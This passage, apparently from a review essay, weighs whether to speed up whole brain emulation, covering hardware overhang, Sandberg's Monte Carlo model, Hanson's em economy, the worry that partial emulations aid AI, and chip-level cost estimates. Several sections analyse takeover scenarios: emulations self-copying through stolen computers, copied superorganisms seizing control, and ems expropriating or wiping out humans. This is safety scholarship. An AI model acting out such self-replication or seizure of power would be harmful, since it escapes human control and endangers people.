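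Most societies would be unprepared for a breakthrough that came after decades of disappointment. Developers would have little time to make the new minds safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to cut corners. Sandberg suggested trying to get emulation early, while hardware was still the limit, because more work on scanning and neuroscience could speed it up straight away. According to the post, the plan could fail if the neuroscience gets stuck, because emulation would then arrive late and have an overhang of its own.

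### Which part comes last

So a lot depends on which ingredient of emulation is the last to be ready. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of a society of emulations, or "ems", considers three possibilities. If computers come last, people will see the change coming and it will be broad. If scanning comes last, people will still see the change coming, but it will be narrower. If models of brain cells come last, the change will be narrow and a surprise. Hanson recommends speeding up work on cell models.

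Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) estimates when emulation might arrive by simulating 100,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly draws the level of biological detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws a curve for the future price of computing, which is fitted to past data and eventually levels off. In the model, serious work on scanning and interpreting brains begins at some point within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten, while the time needed for neuroscience varies much more widely. Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

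In the main version, a fifth of the futures never reach emulation because computing levels off too soon. Among the rest, the median date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data and a plain exponential curve with no levelling off:

| Assumption about computing | Median date | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
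| Main version | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Older data | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |

The plain exponential gives later dates because it follows the long-run trend and ignores a faster stretch after 2000.

The model measures overhang by how many emulations $1 million of computing can run on the day the technology arrives. Sandberg chose that sum because it is roughly the price at which emulations start to compete with human workers. If hardware comes last, $1 million runs between one-thousandth of an emulation and one, because the project can only just afford a single emulation. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, the densest half of the results are below 1,000, but a quarter reach several billion and a tenth reach 10 million billion. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take the most extreme results, which come from futures where the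 brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough follows a long period of cheap computing.

Sandberg advises taking all the predictions "with a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses. The table supports his caution, since changing the curve for computing moves the median date by half a century and makes large overhangs rare.

The model's structure is more useful than its dates. Since emulation arrives only when the last of the three ingredients is ready, faster research can bring it forward only if the hardware is already good enough, and those are the cases with an overhang to reduce. If hardware comes last, faster research leaves the date unchanged but gives more warning, because people will see emulations of small animals while a human brain is still out of reach. So in the model, speeding up research never makes the overhang worse. This is a good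 argument for Eckersley and Sandberg's position, but it has one gap. The model assumes that the computing power an emulation needs is fixed, whereas better neuroscience might reveal a simpler way to run the same brain. Every emulation would then suddenly need less computing power, which has the same effect as a sudden fall in the price of chips.

At present the research looks likely to come last. Several companies already own more chips than one emulation would need by the forum post's estimate, and no one has yet scanned a whole mouse brain. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If chip prices halve every two years until then, computing will be more than 1,000 times cheaper than it is now, as in the late case in the example above. Schons's later dates would mean a much bigger overhang, unless chips stop improving first.

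### Scanning before understanding

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They presumably mean that many scans would be ready when someone worked out how to run them, so the first emulations would not all be copies of one person. That would make it harder for one of Shulman's superorganisms to take over. In his 2014 paper, Sandberg mentions the danger that if scanning comes last, developers may use a few brains as templates for very many emulations.

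Eckersley and Sandberg call this prediction weaker than the one about processors and more dependent on the scenario. It is also in tension with that prediction. If the scans are ready and the understanding is missing, the world is heading for Hanson's surprise while chips keep getting cheaper. The two pieces of advice are compatible only if scanning comes first, cell models soon after, and cheap computers last. Neuroscientists can influence the order of the first two, but they can do almost nothing to affect the price of chips.

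### If computers are easy to steal

The danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states.

An emulation that broke into a computer could use it to run another copy of itself, and the copy could help break into the next one. A small group could grow very quickly without buying anything, and a government could no longer judge a rival's strength by the hardware the rival owned. An overhang would make this worse, since each stolen machine would run more copies. Thieves could also steal emulations from their developers. Hanson expects most ems to fear "mind-theft", because a thief could torture or enslave a stolen copy, or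 learn its secrets.

An early start would limit the value of each theft, but it would not make computers more secure. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation in the open, assuming that the computers running it can be protected.

### A head start on safe AI

Some people want emulation soon because they fear what might come instead. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presents joint work with Shulman, compares emulations with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning designed software that roughly matches human thinking in all areas. Such software could have an enormous range of goals, and Salamon thinks most of them would lead to our deaths if pursued with enough intelligence. An emulation would start with the goals of a particular human. People know roughly what humans are like, so they could prepare some safeguards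 before the technology existed. That knowledge is not entirely comforting, as Salamon illustrated with a picture of marching soldiers.

Emulation might also give a careful developer more time. The United States was about four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the first developer of emulations had the same lead and enough hardware to run them 1,000 times faster than human brains, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up. Ordinary computers would also seem 1,000 times slower to them, so a program that ran for an hour would take about six weeks of their time. They could therefore keep a closer watch on any AI they were testing, but they would also have to wait much longer for experiments that needed a lot of computing.

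The figure of 4,000 years depends on the overhang that Eckersley and Sandberg want to avoid. At the fivefold speed-up estimated in the forum post, a four-year lead gives the leader only 20 subjective years. Emulation might therefore bring a gentle transition if it comes early, or give the leader a long time to think if it comes late, but it is hard to see how it could do both.

There are other reasons to discount the figure. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, so no individual could work through the whole period, and fresh copies would have to learn what earlier ones knew. The leader would also have to spend the time on safety instead of extending its lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a large lead can be careful without risking a loss. But in practice a team might not believe its lead was secure, and a thief could end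 that lead by copying one file.

Salamon and Shulman themselves did not think a world of emulations would be stable, partly because of the takeovers and lost values that Shulman's paper describes, and partly because emulated researchers could build AGI faster than human ones. Developers might also edit emulations' brains to make them cleverer, and edited brains could "become inhuman fast". Salamon thought humanity's chances were probably better with emulation than without it. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, because better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. The talk's conclusion was only that speeding up emulation was worth investigating.

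Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations concerned with existential risk, was more sceptical at a 2019 workshop. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) reports that he doubted emulation would help people keep up with AI, because little could have been done to keep horses competitive with cars. He also worried about emulations that are very capable but not quite human. If giving up part of one's humanity brought some other advantage, emulation could itself set off the runaway change that people fear from AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that emulations are a known quantity, because that claim is much less true of a copy changed by competition than of an exact copy.

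Interest in the idea grew again as AI improved. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting, chaired by Sandberg and Allison Duettmann, where about thirty researchers discussed whether faster work on emulation could reduce the danger from AI. The report gives three conditions: AGI must not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort must be able to speed emulation up significantly, and the effort must not create other risks or ethical problems.

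The first condition now looks the hardest to meet. According to the forum post, expert forecasts for human emulation and for AGI barely overlap, and emulation might follow AGI by several years. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed the possibility of uploading a human brain within five years, or by 2028. A US programme's goal for that year is to have scanned only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain. Reaching emulation before AGI therefore seems a poor reason to hurry, unless governments or developers slow AI down a great deal.

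### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson is less worried about the outcome. In *The Age of Em*, the economy doubles every few weeks and a typical em runs 1,000 times faster than a human. By the time developers have scanned about 1,000 people who can compete for jobs and found as many useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages are within a factor of four of the cost of hardware. Ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day, and most are short-lived copies that end or retire when their task is done.

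Hanson still thinks this world would be good by utilitarian standards. It would have enormous numbers of people who found their lives worth living. They would be free of hunger, pain and disease, and would spend their leisure in beautiful virtual surroundings. They would mostly regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they chose not to remember.

Humans would be unable to earn a living, but those with property could do well. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson compares them to today's retirees. Workers could kill pensioners and take their savings, but they don't, partly because this would threaten the institutions that everyone else relies on. If investments doubled as fast as the economy, even a small amount of wealth would soon be enough to live on. People with nothing to invest would presumably need help.

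When a questioner asked whether such rapid growth might tear society apart, Hanson replied that the economy can grow only as fast as people can adapt. That is a fair answer about ordinary disruption, which slows growth as it happens, but it is less reassuring about a war or a coup, which might slow growth only after the damage is done. Hanson also says the talk covers the period after the transition, once things have settled down. People who fear a race worry mostly about the transition itself, so much of Hanson's picture could be right without addressing their concern.

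The economist Bryan Caplan criticised the book on Econlib (2016). He thinks that ems would soon develop a separate identity and greatly outnumber the humans who owned most of the wealth. In a later exchange there, Hanson says that the book offers "a reasonable hope" of human survival but few guarantees, and little insight into what might follow the year or two that the age of em would last. Caplan replies that the ems would probably wipe out biological humans within a year. He calculates that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance per human year would be around 40 per cent.

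Caplan's arithmetic implies about 100 generations of ems per human year and assumes that each generation carries the same independent risk. The risk might not build up that way if, for example, the first few generations established laws that later ones kept. The annual risk also depends on how fast the ems run. If 100 generations pass in a year at a speed-up of 1,000, then half a generation passes at a speed-up of five, and the annual risk falls to about 0.25 per cent. So Caplan's objection, if it works, supports developing emulations while computers are slow.

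Caplan also thinks that political, economic and technological bottlenecks will stop the economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone a month. If he is right, Hanson's forecast is wrong and one of the main reasons to race no longer holds, because coming second would be a much smaller disadvantage.

### When an earlier start helps

An earlier start reduces the overhang only if computing is still getting cheaper, and the size of the reduction depends on how much sooner emulation arrives. If prices halve every two years, bringing emulation forward by five years means computing is nearly six times as expensive when emulation arrives. This could reduce an overhang of 1,000 to less than 200, which might give governments some valuable time. But it would only reduce an overhang of a billion to about 180 million, and the shock would be much the same. If chips had already stopped improving, an earlier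 start would bring the race forward without reducing the overhang.

How developers bring emulation forward also matters. A single public project could reduce the overhang without adding competitors. If a dozen rival companies sped up the work instead, the smaller overhang might not make up for the precautions they gave up to stay ahead.

People might not use the time that delay gives them to prepare. Sandberg's 2010 post says people have little incentive to maintain defences against a breakthrough that no one expects. At the 2019 workshop, Sandberg said it would be better to meet the dangers of AI early, while they are manageable, than to have systems that work well until it is too late to stop them. Ten expensive emulations would probably make people take the dangers more seriously than twenty years of papers about hypothetical ones. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take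 Over the World?* takes a middle view. It warns that if we wait until uploading is available, it could be too late to decide what to do about it, and that we may eventually need to restrict some lines of research.

Holding back neuroscience increases the overhang if chips keep improving in the meantime. Slowing chip progress instead would avoid this, and *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that governments could do it because a few companies make most of the world's chips in a small number of very expensive factories. But the paper also predicts that slower chips would delay emulation more than designed AI, which may need much less computing power. Slowing chips would therefore make emulation less likely to come first.

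If AI comes first, the overhang may matter less than people in this debate have assumed. Jacob Cannell, a speaker at the 2023 workshop, argued that emulation has to cost no more than AGI to make economic sense. If cheaper AI were already doing the work, 10,000 new emulations would change the labour market very little, however suddenly they appeared. They could still be dangerous if they were better than AI at something important, or if someone trusted them with power because they were human.

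## The case against emulation research because it feeds AI

Some critics of emulation research worry about its intermediate results, though they have little against emulations themselves. A team that can copy part of a brain has something an AI developer could use, long before it can emulate a whole person.

### Bostrom's two transitions

Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, raised an early version of this worry in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Better scanning and better models of neurons could also help developers build brain-inspired AI, which uses principles or algorithms found in the brain without copying any individual. Pushing for emulation might therefore produce brain-inspired AI instead, and Bostrom thought this could be worse than AI designed from scratch. A developer could copy part of how the brain works without understanding it, and would then have little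 idea what goals the finished system would pursue.

Even if emulation did come first, AI would probably follow, so humanity would have to get through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose AI would bring a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it came first, and the arrival of emulations would bring a 10 per cent chance. Having emulation first is then safer only if it cuts the later risk from AI almost in half, to below about 11 per cent, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 is roughly 0.2. Emulated researchers with plenty of subjective time might manage that.

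Bostrom did not rule out emulation, but he thought the case for promoting it was strongest for someone who is very pessimistic about controlling AI, worries little about brain-inspired AI or a second transition, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time by default. That last expectation was more plausible in 2014 than it is now.

### Harmful until it succeeds

More recently, critics have extended the worry about brain-inspired AI, arguing that emulation research does harm by default. They accept that a true human emulation, one that behaves like a person for years and not just seconds, would be a great help. It would start out with human values, and could then make itself clever enough to protect everyone from dangerous AI. They think this would be worth the considerable risk that the emulation damaged its values or became corrupted by power. But they object that the benefit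 comes only at the very end of the research. They roughly estimate that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and that a project that makes serious progress is much more likely to land in that range than beyond it.

The first step of the argument is that partial emulations, working software copies of some part or function of a brain, will come before whole ones. Some targets are much harder to capture than others. A mouse brain is easier than a human one, common cell types are easier than rare ones, and electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier than chemical changes that unfold over days. Researchers will make progress on these at different speeds. No current method yields nothing for years and then a complete brain, though such a method is conceivable.

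The critics then argue that AI developers could use what the researchers find. In their example, a team emulates a mouse as a rehearsal for emulating a human. Someone else could take the emulated cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of its learning, make it many times larger, and train it the way developers train other AI systems. The team may not have intended to build AI, but its results or methods would have got out.

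One reply is that copying a brain may not explain how it works. Developers can inspect every number inside a modern AI model and still understand little of how it works, and they might learn just as little from an emulated mouse cortex. That seems right, but the developer in the example only needs a component that learns well and doesn't have to understand it.

Critics also pose a dilemma for people who hope that emulation will keep humans ahead of AI. If AI can do everything important that the human brain can, an emulation adds little. If the brain has an important ability that AI lacks, the team building the emulation must at some point put that ability into a computer, probably well before it has finished copying everything that makes a person decent. This is the most persuasive part of the argument because it uses the optimists' own premise.

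The critics' argument is weaker in its definition of a partial emulation, which includes an accurate long-term model of a single neuron and even the tools and knowledge for making one. Under this definition, partial emulations will almost certainly come first, but it is much less certain that each would be useful to an AI developer. A model of one neuron might only do what a small artificial network already does with less computation.

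The prediction that projects will stall looks safer, given how long researchers have been trying to emulate a worm.

### Filling gaps with machine learning

The obvious way for emulation researchers to fill in missing data is to use machine learning. If they cannot measure how a type of neuron behaves, they can adjust its simulated settings until the whole model behaves like the animal. Researchers have already done something like this with flies, training one model to match behaviour and another to perform a task well.

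The critics think that using training to fill gaps in an emulation makes a project more dangerous. A network can be useful in many ways, and far fewer of them match how a particular human brain works. Training finds whichever settings work, so each gap it fills is likely to add ability without making the system much more human. The critics imagine a copy that is just like its original for 30 seconds but learns from experience by rules that came from training rather than from a brain. Over weeks it would become increasingly alien. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a summary of part of Bostrom's book, mentions a similar possibility, a copy that can do some human tasks but is alien in other respects. The worm connectome that Brunton and colleagues attached to a fly's body is a small example of a result that is credited to the brain map but comes from a trained component.

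*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, posted under the name djbinder in April 2026, offers some biological support for the idea that ability is easier to copy than character. Binder points out that people can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, so the rules by which neurons pass signals from moment to moment seem fairly robust. The rules by which neurons change over hours and days are more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and a change to one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore be coherent and capable but behave like someone permanently on a drug. Binder uses this argument to question the value of emulations, but it supports the critics' case equally well.

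### Sealed projects and blind copies

A single well-funded project could try to stop partial results from getting out by keeping everything secret until it had a complete human emulation. The critics think this is implausible. A human emulation would be by far the most complex thing people have ever made, and the work would take many years, during which staff would leave and take what they know with them. Even the news that something is possible helps others to repeat it.

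According to Binder's figures, scanning one human brain in a year would alone take about 16,000 microscopes, of a kind that nobody yet makes in such numbers, and between 1,500 and 4,000 workers at the peak. Most of those workers would be preparing tissue or building microscopes and would know nothing about how the brain learns, so the important secrets might be confined to a much smaller group. But that group would still need to test its ideas against other people's data and hire from a very small field.

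A project could also try to copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. A team could do this with a scanner that recorded every atom and a computer that could simulate them all, but no one has a method close to that. Every proposal for making emulation practical leaves out detail, and researchers have to understand what matters to know what they can leave out. They usually learn this by building and testing small pieces. A technique that could copy a whole brain could also copy a cubic centimetre of cortex.

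A third way around the problem would be to leave out learning. This assumes that the valuable algorithms are in the brain's slow chemistry and that fast electrical signals are enough for thought. Critics reply that such a copy might be accurate for only half a minute, and that existing language models are already about as useful as a human who lasts one minute. A group of copies could pass notes, but 30 seconds is hardly long enough to tell a good note from a bad one. Copies that stayed accurate for weeks or months would be much more useful, but they would need most of the learning rules that the project had hoped to leave out.

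Critics allow some exceptions. An emulation that cannot learn might prove easy to make and more useful than they expect. AI developers might find partial emulations hard to exploit. Another group might already have worked out the brain's learning algorithms but not yet built anything dangerous with them, in which case an emulation project would have little left to reveal and little reason not to race to finish. Critics also exempt research that maps the brain's wiring without trying to work out how it learns.

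### Byrnes and the case for connectomics

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued for connectome research since 2023. He mostly agrees that projects aimed at a full human emulation are harmful, but thinks a connectome would help AI safety much more than it would advance AI's abilities.

The argument depends on dividing the brain into two parts. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm. Anyone who worked out that algorithm could build powerful AI, but a complete map of the cortex would not bring them much closer. Researchers already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and the densely mapped cubic millimetre. Because the pattern repeats, a thousand more cubic millimetres would mostly show the same thing. A connectome is also a snapshot, so it might show what an animal knows, but not how the animal works out something new, which is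 the ability that matters.

The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the innate drives, such as hunger, loneliness and perhaps compassion. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers characterise about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries at that rate, but a connectome could show which to study first. If people can be kind because of how these circuits work, engineers who understood the circuits might be able to build AI that is kind for similar reasons.

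Byrnes adds that developers don't need to understand human drives to build powerful AI. A learning system has a part that defines success and a part that gets better at achieving it, and developers can make very capable systems while giving little thought to the first. So research on human drives would not give capabilities researchers anything they were about to need. The research also might never happen unless people interested in safety fund it. Byrnes wants to start now, because even a basic human connectome might not exist until 2040 or 2050.

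Byrnes also doubts that anyone will get far by copying the brain without understanding it. The fastest modern computer cannot simulate the individual transistors of *Pong*, a video game from 1972, quickly enough to play it. If brains are similarly hard to simulate part by part, a crude copy would be dangerous only if it captured how people figure things out, and a developer would have to understand that process to capture it.

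The critics answer that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and that publishing it would probably make partial emulations much easier to build. They also distrust any claim that research helps safety more than capability. AI researchers have often said this about their own work, with bad results in the critics' view, and funders could not tell in advance which claims were sound. Research that is safe to publish may be safe only because it avoids the hardest questions about how intelligent minds come to have stable values. Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction. A bad record justifies examining new arguments of this kind harshly, but not rejecting them without examination.

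Byrnes and the critics agree that a connectome carries some risk of speeding up AI. They differ over how much delay they would give up for a better chance of making AI safe. The critics have little hope of solving the safety problem soon, so they focus mostly on delaying AI. Byrnes expects AI to arrive whatever anyone does and wants as much preparation as possible. His division of the brain suggests a compromise, in which a project could map the hypothalamus and the regions around it but not the cortex. This would meet the objection to publishing the cortex, but it would be of little use to anyone who wants to emulate a person.

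### Who would use the results

The critics think brain research has not yet got far enough to offer AI developers much, so they don't claim that AI has taken much from neuroscience so far. They do need to show that developers would use more if it were available, and the evidence for that is fairly good.

SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (June 2026) described a company raising money for more or less this purpose. Flourish builds AI models inspired by the human brain. It reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, about a fifth of it from Bezos and some of the rest from Alphabet's investment arm. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded the company in 2025 with the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon.

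The company plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, and to study cortical columns, the repeated structures that many neuroscientists think do much of the cortex's processing. It says it wants to save energy. By its own figures, a high-end graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and the company hopes to cut that energy use by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before that, it wants to put a model that can learn continuously on consumer devices.

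Today's brain models lack continuous learning, the ability critics most fear to see copied. As far as outsiders know, Flourish has found nothing yet, so it is evidence of demand but not of success. It also weakens the critics' case in one way. Binder puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. If one company with many times that budget is already looking for the brain's algorithms directly, abstaining from emulation research may not delay the discovery by much.

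### About a day

Binder thinks both the hopes and the fears about emulation are exaggerated, mainly because AI will arrive first. Binder expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which is sooner than almost any forecast for human emulation. Bradley and Saad similarly call progress on emulation modest compared with progress in AI.

Even very capable AI would need months or longer to produce an emulation. It could do the proofreading and plan the experiments, but it could not make living cells mature faster. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can test how they change with experience, and researchers would need at least one batch to find the rules and another to check them. Then they would have to scan and emulate at least one mouse, and repeat the work if they had missed something. Only then would it make sense to scan a human brain,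 which would destroy it and take another two to four months. Binder estimates a total of about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, and more realistically over a year.

To estimate the harm, Binder asks how much $100 million of emulation research would speed up AI. The world spends perhaps $1–2 billion a year on the kinds of neuroscience that might be relevant, so $100 million would pay for about 7 per cent of an extra year, or 26 days. Neuroscience accounts for perhaps 3 per cent of progress in AI, so those 26 days would speed up AI by about 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high one is four. Binder describes these figures as rough, and they come from an appendix that Binder produced with the help of the AI model Claude.

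The 3 per cent rests mostly on history. Counting generously, Binder credits neuroscience with about a fifth of the major advances in neural networks since the field began, about 5 per cent of those in the past 15 years, and almost none in the past five. Ideas have often gone the other way. For example, a well-known learning method that resembles the brain's dopamine signals came from psychology and mathematics, nearly a decade before neuroscientists found the resemblance. Also, if neuroscience were a much better investment than AI companies think, they would be making a strange mistake, given that they spend $100–200 billion a year on research.

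Binder also allows for the possibility that current methods stop improving and the missing idea is in the brain. If there is a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years, neuroscience's share of progress rises to 10 per cent, and $100 million speeds up AI by an average of two or three days. The money would have roughly a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years and would otherwise have no effect on when it arrives.

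### Why the two sides disagree

Binder assumes that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The critics deny this. They think ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, but that emulation research is different because it has to reproduce the abilities that make brains powerful. If they are right, the historical record is a poor guide to the future, and Binder's estimate could be far too low. But even ten times that estimate would be only about a week.

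Binder and the critics also have different projects in mind. The critics are warning about a project that gets close to a human emulation, which would need far more than $100 million. At Binder's rate, a project costing $30 billion would bring AI forward by about eight months, or by two years if neuroscience's share is 10 per cent. This extrapolation is crude, since later money might achieve less, or more as the work nears completion. But it suggests that someone could accept both Binder's estimate for a small grant and the critics' warning about a crash programme.

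Even if the harm from speeding up AI is small, it could exceed the benefit of the research. Binder estimates the benefit of the same $100 million by supposing that governments halt AI development and researchers use the time to build emulations. The money would make emulations ready about nine days sooner, which matters only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those nine days. The chance of that is about 0.3 per cent, by Binder's estimate. Binder also gives a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and emulations turn out to be useful, and supposes that they would then cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million.

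Binder does not compare this benefit with the harm from bringing AI forward by about a day. If delaying AI by a year would lower existential risk by one percentage point, then losing 0.8 of a day raises it by about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. The harm and the benefit are equal if a year's delay lowers the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. So Binder's figures may support the critics' view that the research is harmful on balance, though they also imply that the net effect is tiny. They leave out any effects emulation might have on people other than through AI. The figures don't warrant much confidence, but there is little better to go on, since 80,000 Hours knew of nobody working full time on whether people should pursue emulation at all.

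The sharpest disagreement is over the halt. Some supporters of emulation say that leaks would not matter. They argue that AI companies will build superintelligence anyway if there is no halt, and that emulation is the safest thing left to fund if there is one. Critics reply that a halt would be hardest to maintain against new ideas, because these don't need giant data centres, and that emulation research would keep supplying them under another name. Binder's estimate of a day does little to answer this concern, because neuroscience's share of AI progress is small partly because AI companies do so much research of their own. If a halt stopped most of that research, a larger share of the remaining progress could come from neuroscience.

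## How fast and how capable emulations would be

People fear a race largely because they think emulations would be fast, cheap and numerous. Estimates of their top speed range from about five to a million times human speed, and most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the computer.

### Hanson's million

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson derives the high figure in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at between 0.5 and 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. The second compares reaction times. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. If 10,000 of those cycles were enough for a program to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of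 a second, over a million times sooner than the neuron.

Hanson also expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in line with its speed, because neurons work in parallel and an operator could divide them among more processors. Running an emulation 1,000 times faster would then cost about 1,000 times as much per clock hour, but about the same per subjective hour.

The signal comparison assumes a computer no bigger than a brain, and the reaction-time comparison assumes that energy and cooling are cheap enough to use the fastest circuits. Present machines meet neither condition. A hall of computers 150 metres across is about a thousand times as long as a brain, so the advantage over the fastest nerve fibres falls from a factor of about a million to about a thousand. Ordinary processors run at one or two billion cycles a second. At a billion, 10,000 cycles take 10 microseconds, and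 the speed-up falls to a factor of 2,000, even if every neuron has its own processor.

### What today's chips allow

Binder's estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts millions of neurons on each chip. The costs and fivefold speed-up cited earlier come from this estimate.

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out the computing needs of two models, and Binder starts with the more detailed one. This model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Running 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses in real time would take 14 billion billion operations a second, 98 per cent of them for the synapses. About 209,000 H100 chips could do the arithmetic.

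Moving the data would be harder. A simple program reads every synapse at every step, 10,000 times a second, and reading memory that fast would take 900,000 chips even on generous assumptions. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 per cent of those updates change nothing. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, which cuts the work on synapses several hundredfold. Binder expects the whole emulation to speed up by only 10 to 50 times, because the program must still update the neurons at every step and deliver each spike to targets scattered across thousands of chips.

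After that, the main problem is storage, since the computer has to hold every synapse in memory whether or not it is active. At 16 bytes each, the synapses take up 2.7 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Adding what the emulation needs in order to learn roughly doubles this, and storing some of the numbers less precisely brings it back down to about 3.5. Binder then supposes that developers can delete the weakest synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and costs about $2 an hour to rent, which gives these rounded figures:

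| Synapses deleted | Memory (petabytes) | H100s | Cost per clock hour | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 | 17 |
| Moderate number | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 9 |
| Large number | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |

The last column follows from Binder's figures for the neurons. With 20,000 chips, each chip holds 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to advance them by one step. A step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so the emulation could run at most nine times faster than a brain, even if the chips exchanged spikes instantly. Binder therefore settles on five times human speed, which gives the chips 20 microseconds per step and leaves about nine of those for communication.

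These estimates depend heavily on two assumptions. The central figure of 20,000 chips assumes that synapses can be deleted, and nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still behaves properly afterwards. The speed limit assumes that a developer uses only as many chips as the memory requires. A developer who cared more about speed than cost could spread the same emulation over 200,000 chips. The arithmetic would then take about one microsecond per step, and if communication took another two, the emulation would run about 30 times faster than a brain, for $400,000 an hour. Binder's firmer limit is 100 times faster than a brain, because at that speed a step would last only about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

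The cost of a subjective hour is harder to reduce. Dividing the cost by the highest speed gives about $4,600 in every row of the table, because the arithmetic for the neurons costs that much no matter how many chips share it.

Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that halving an emulation's speed halves the computing it needs but does not change the memory it needs. Once memory is the main cost, slowing the emulation further saves little. Hanson's middle estimate is that this happens at one ten-billionth of human speed. On Binder's figures it happens at about four times human speed, because storing the synapses already takes 20,000 expensive chips. An operator with that hardware would run an emulation at nearly full speed or pause it.

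### The largest simulations so far

Nobody has run a human-scale model as fast as a brain. The usual comparison is the Fudan group's simulation, which used 14,012 graphics chips. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Binder quotes the slower result, but the faster one is fairer to compare with an estimate that assumes low firing rates. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) adds that memory determined how many neurons each chip could hold, which supports Binder's view of the bottleneck.

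Other groups have built smaller but much more detailed models. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Each neuron has hundreds of compartments, and the model runs up to 32 times slower than a living brain. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that a simulation of a monkey brain with six billion neurons could fit on the same machine. He cautioned that a full-scale model can still leave things out or get them wrong.

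In *CerebroSim* (September 2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many synapses as the Fudan group. They used most of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that had recently been ranked the world's fastest (Ware, *Chinese supercomputer leapfrogs best US machines to be ranked world's fastest*, 2026). They don't report how fast the simulation ran relative to real time. They used simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Brain scans determined only how likely one region was to connect to another, and the program picked the individual connections at random.

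Random synapses take less memory because the program can regenerate each one from a seed number whenever a spike uses it, instead of storing it. In a test on less than 1 per cent of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the usual amount. An emulation of a particular person would have to store every synapse, because no seed number could regenerate them.

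Other features of the work suggest Binder may be too pessimistic. Spikes take time to travel along nerve fibres, about 76 steps on average in this model, so the program can send most of them early, while the processors do other work. Binder assumes every chip waits for the others at each step. Feng and colleagues also had over nine petabytes of ordinary memory available, several times what a person's synapses would need, whereas Binder counts only the fast memory built into each H100. If inactive synapses could be stored in slower memory, an emulation would need fewer chips, but it would run more slowly because each chip would have more neurons to update.

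### What could overturn the estimate

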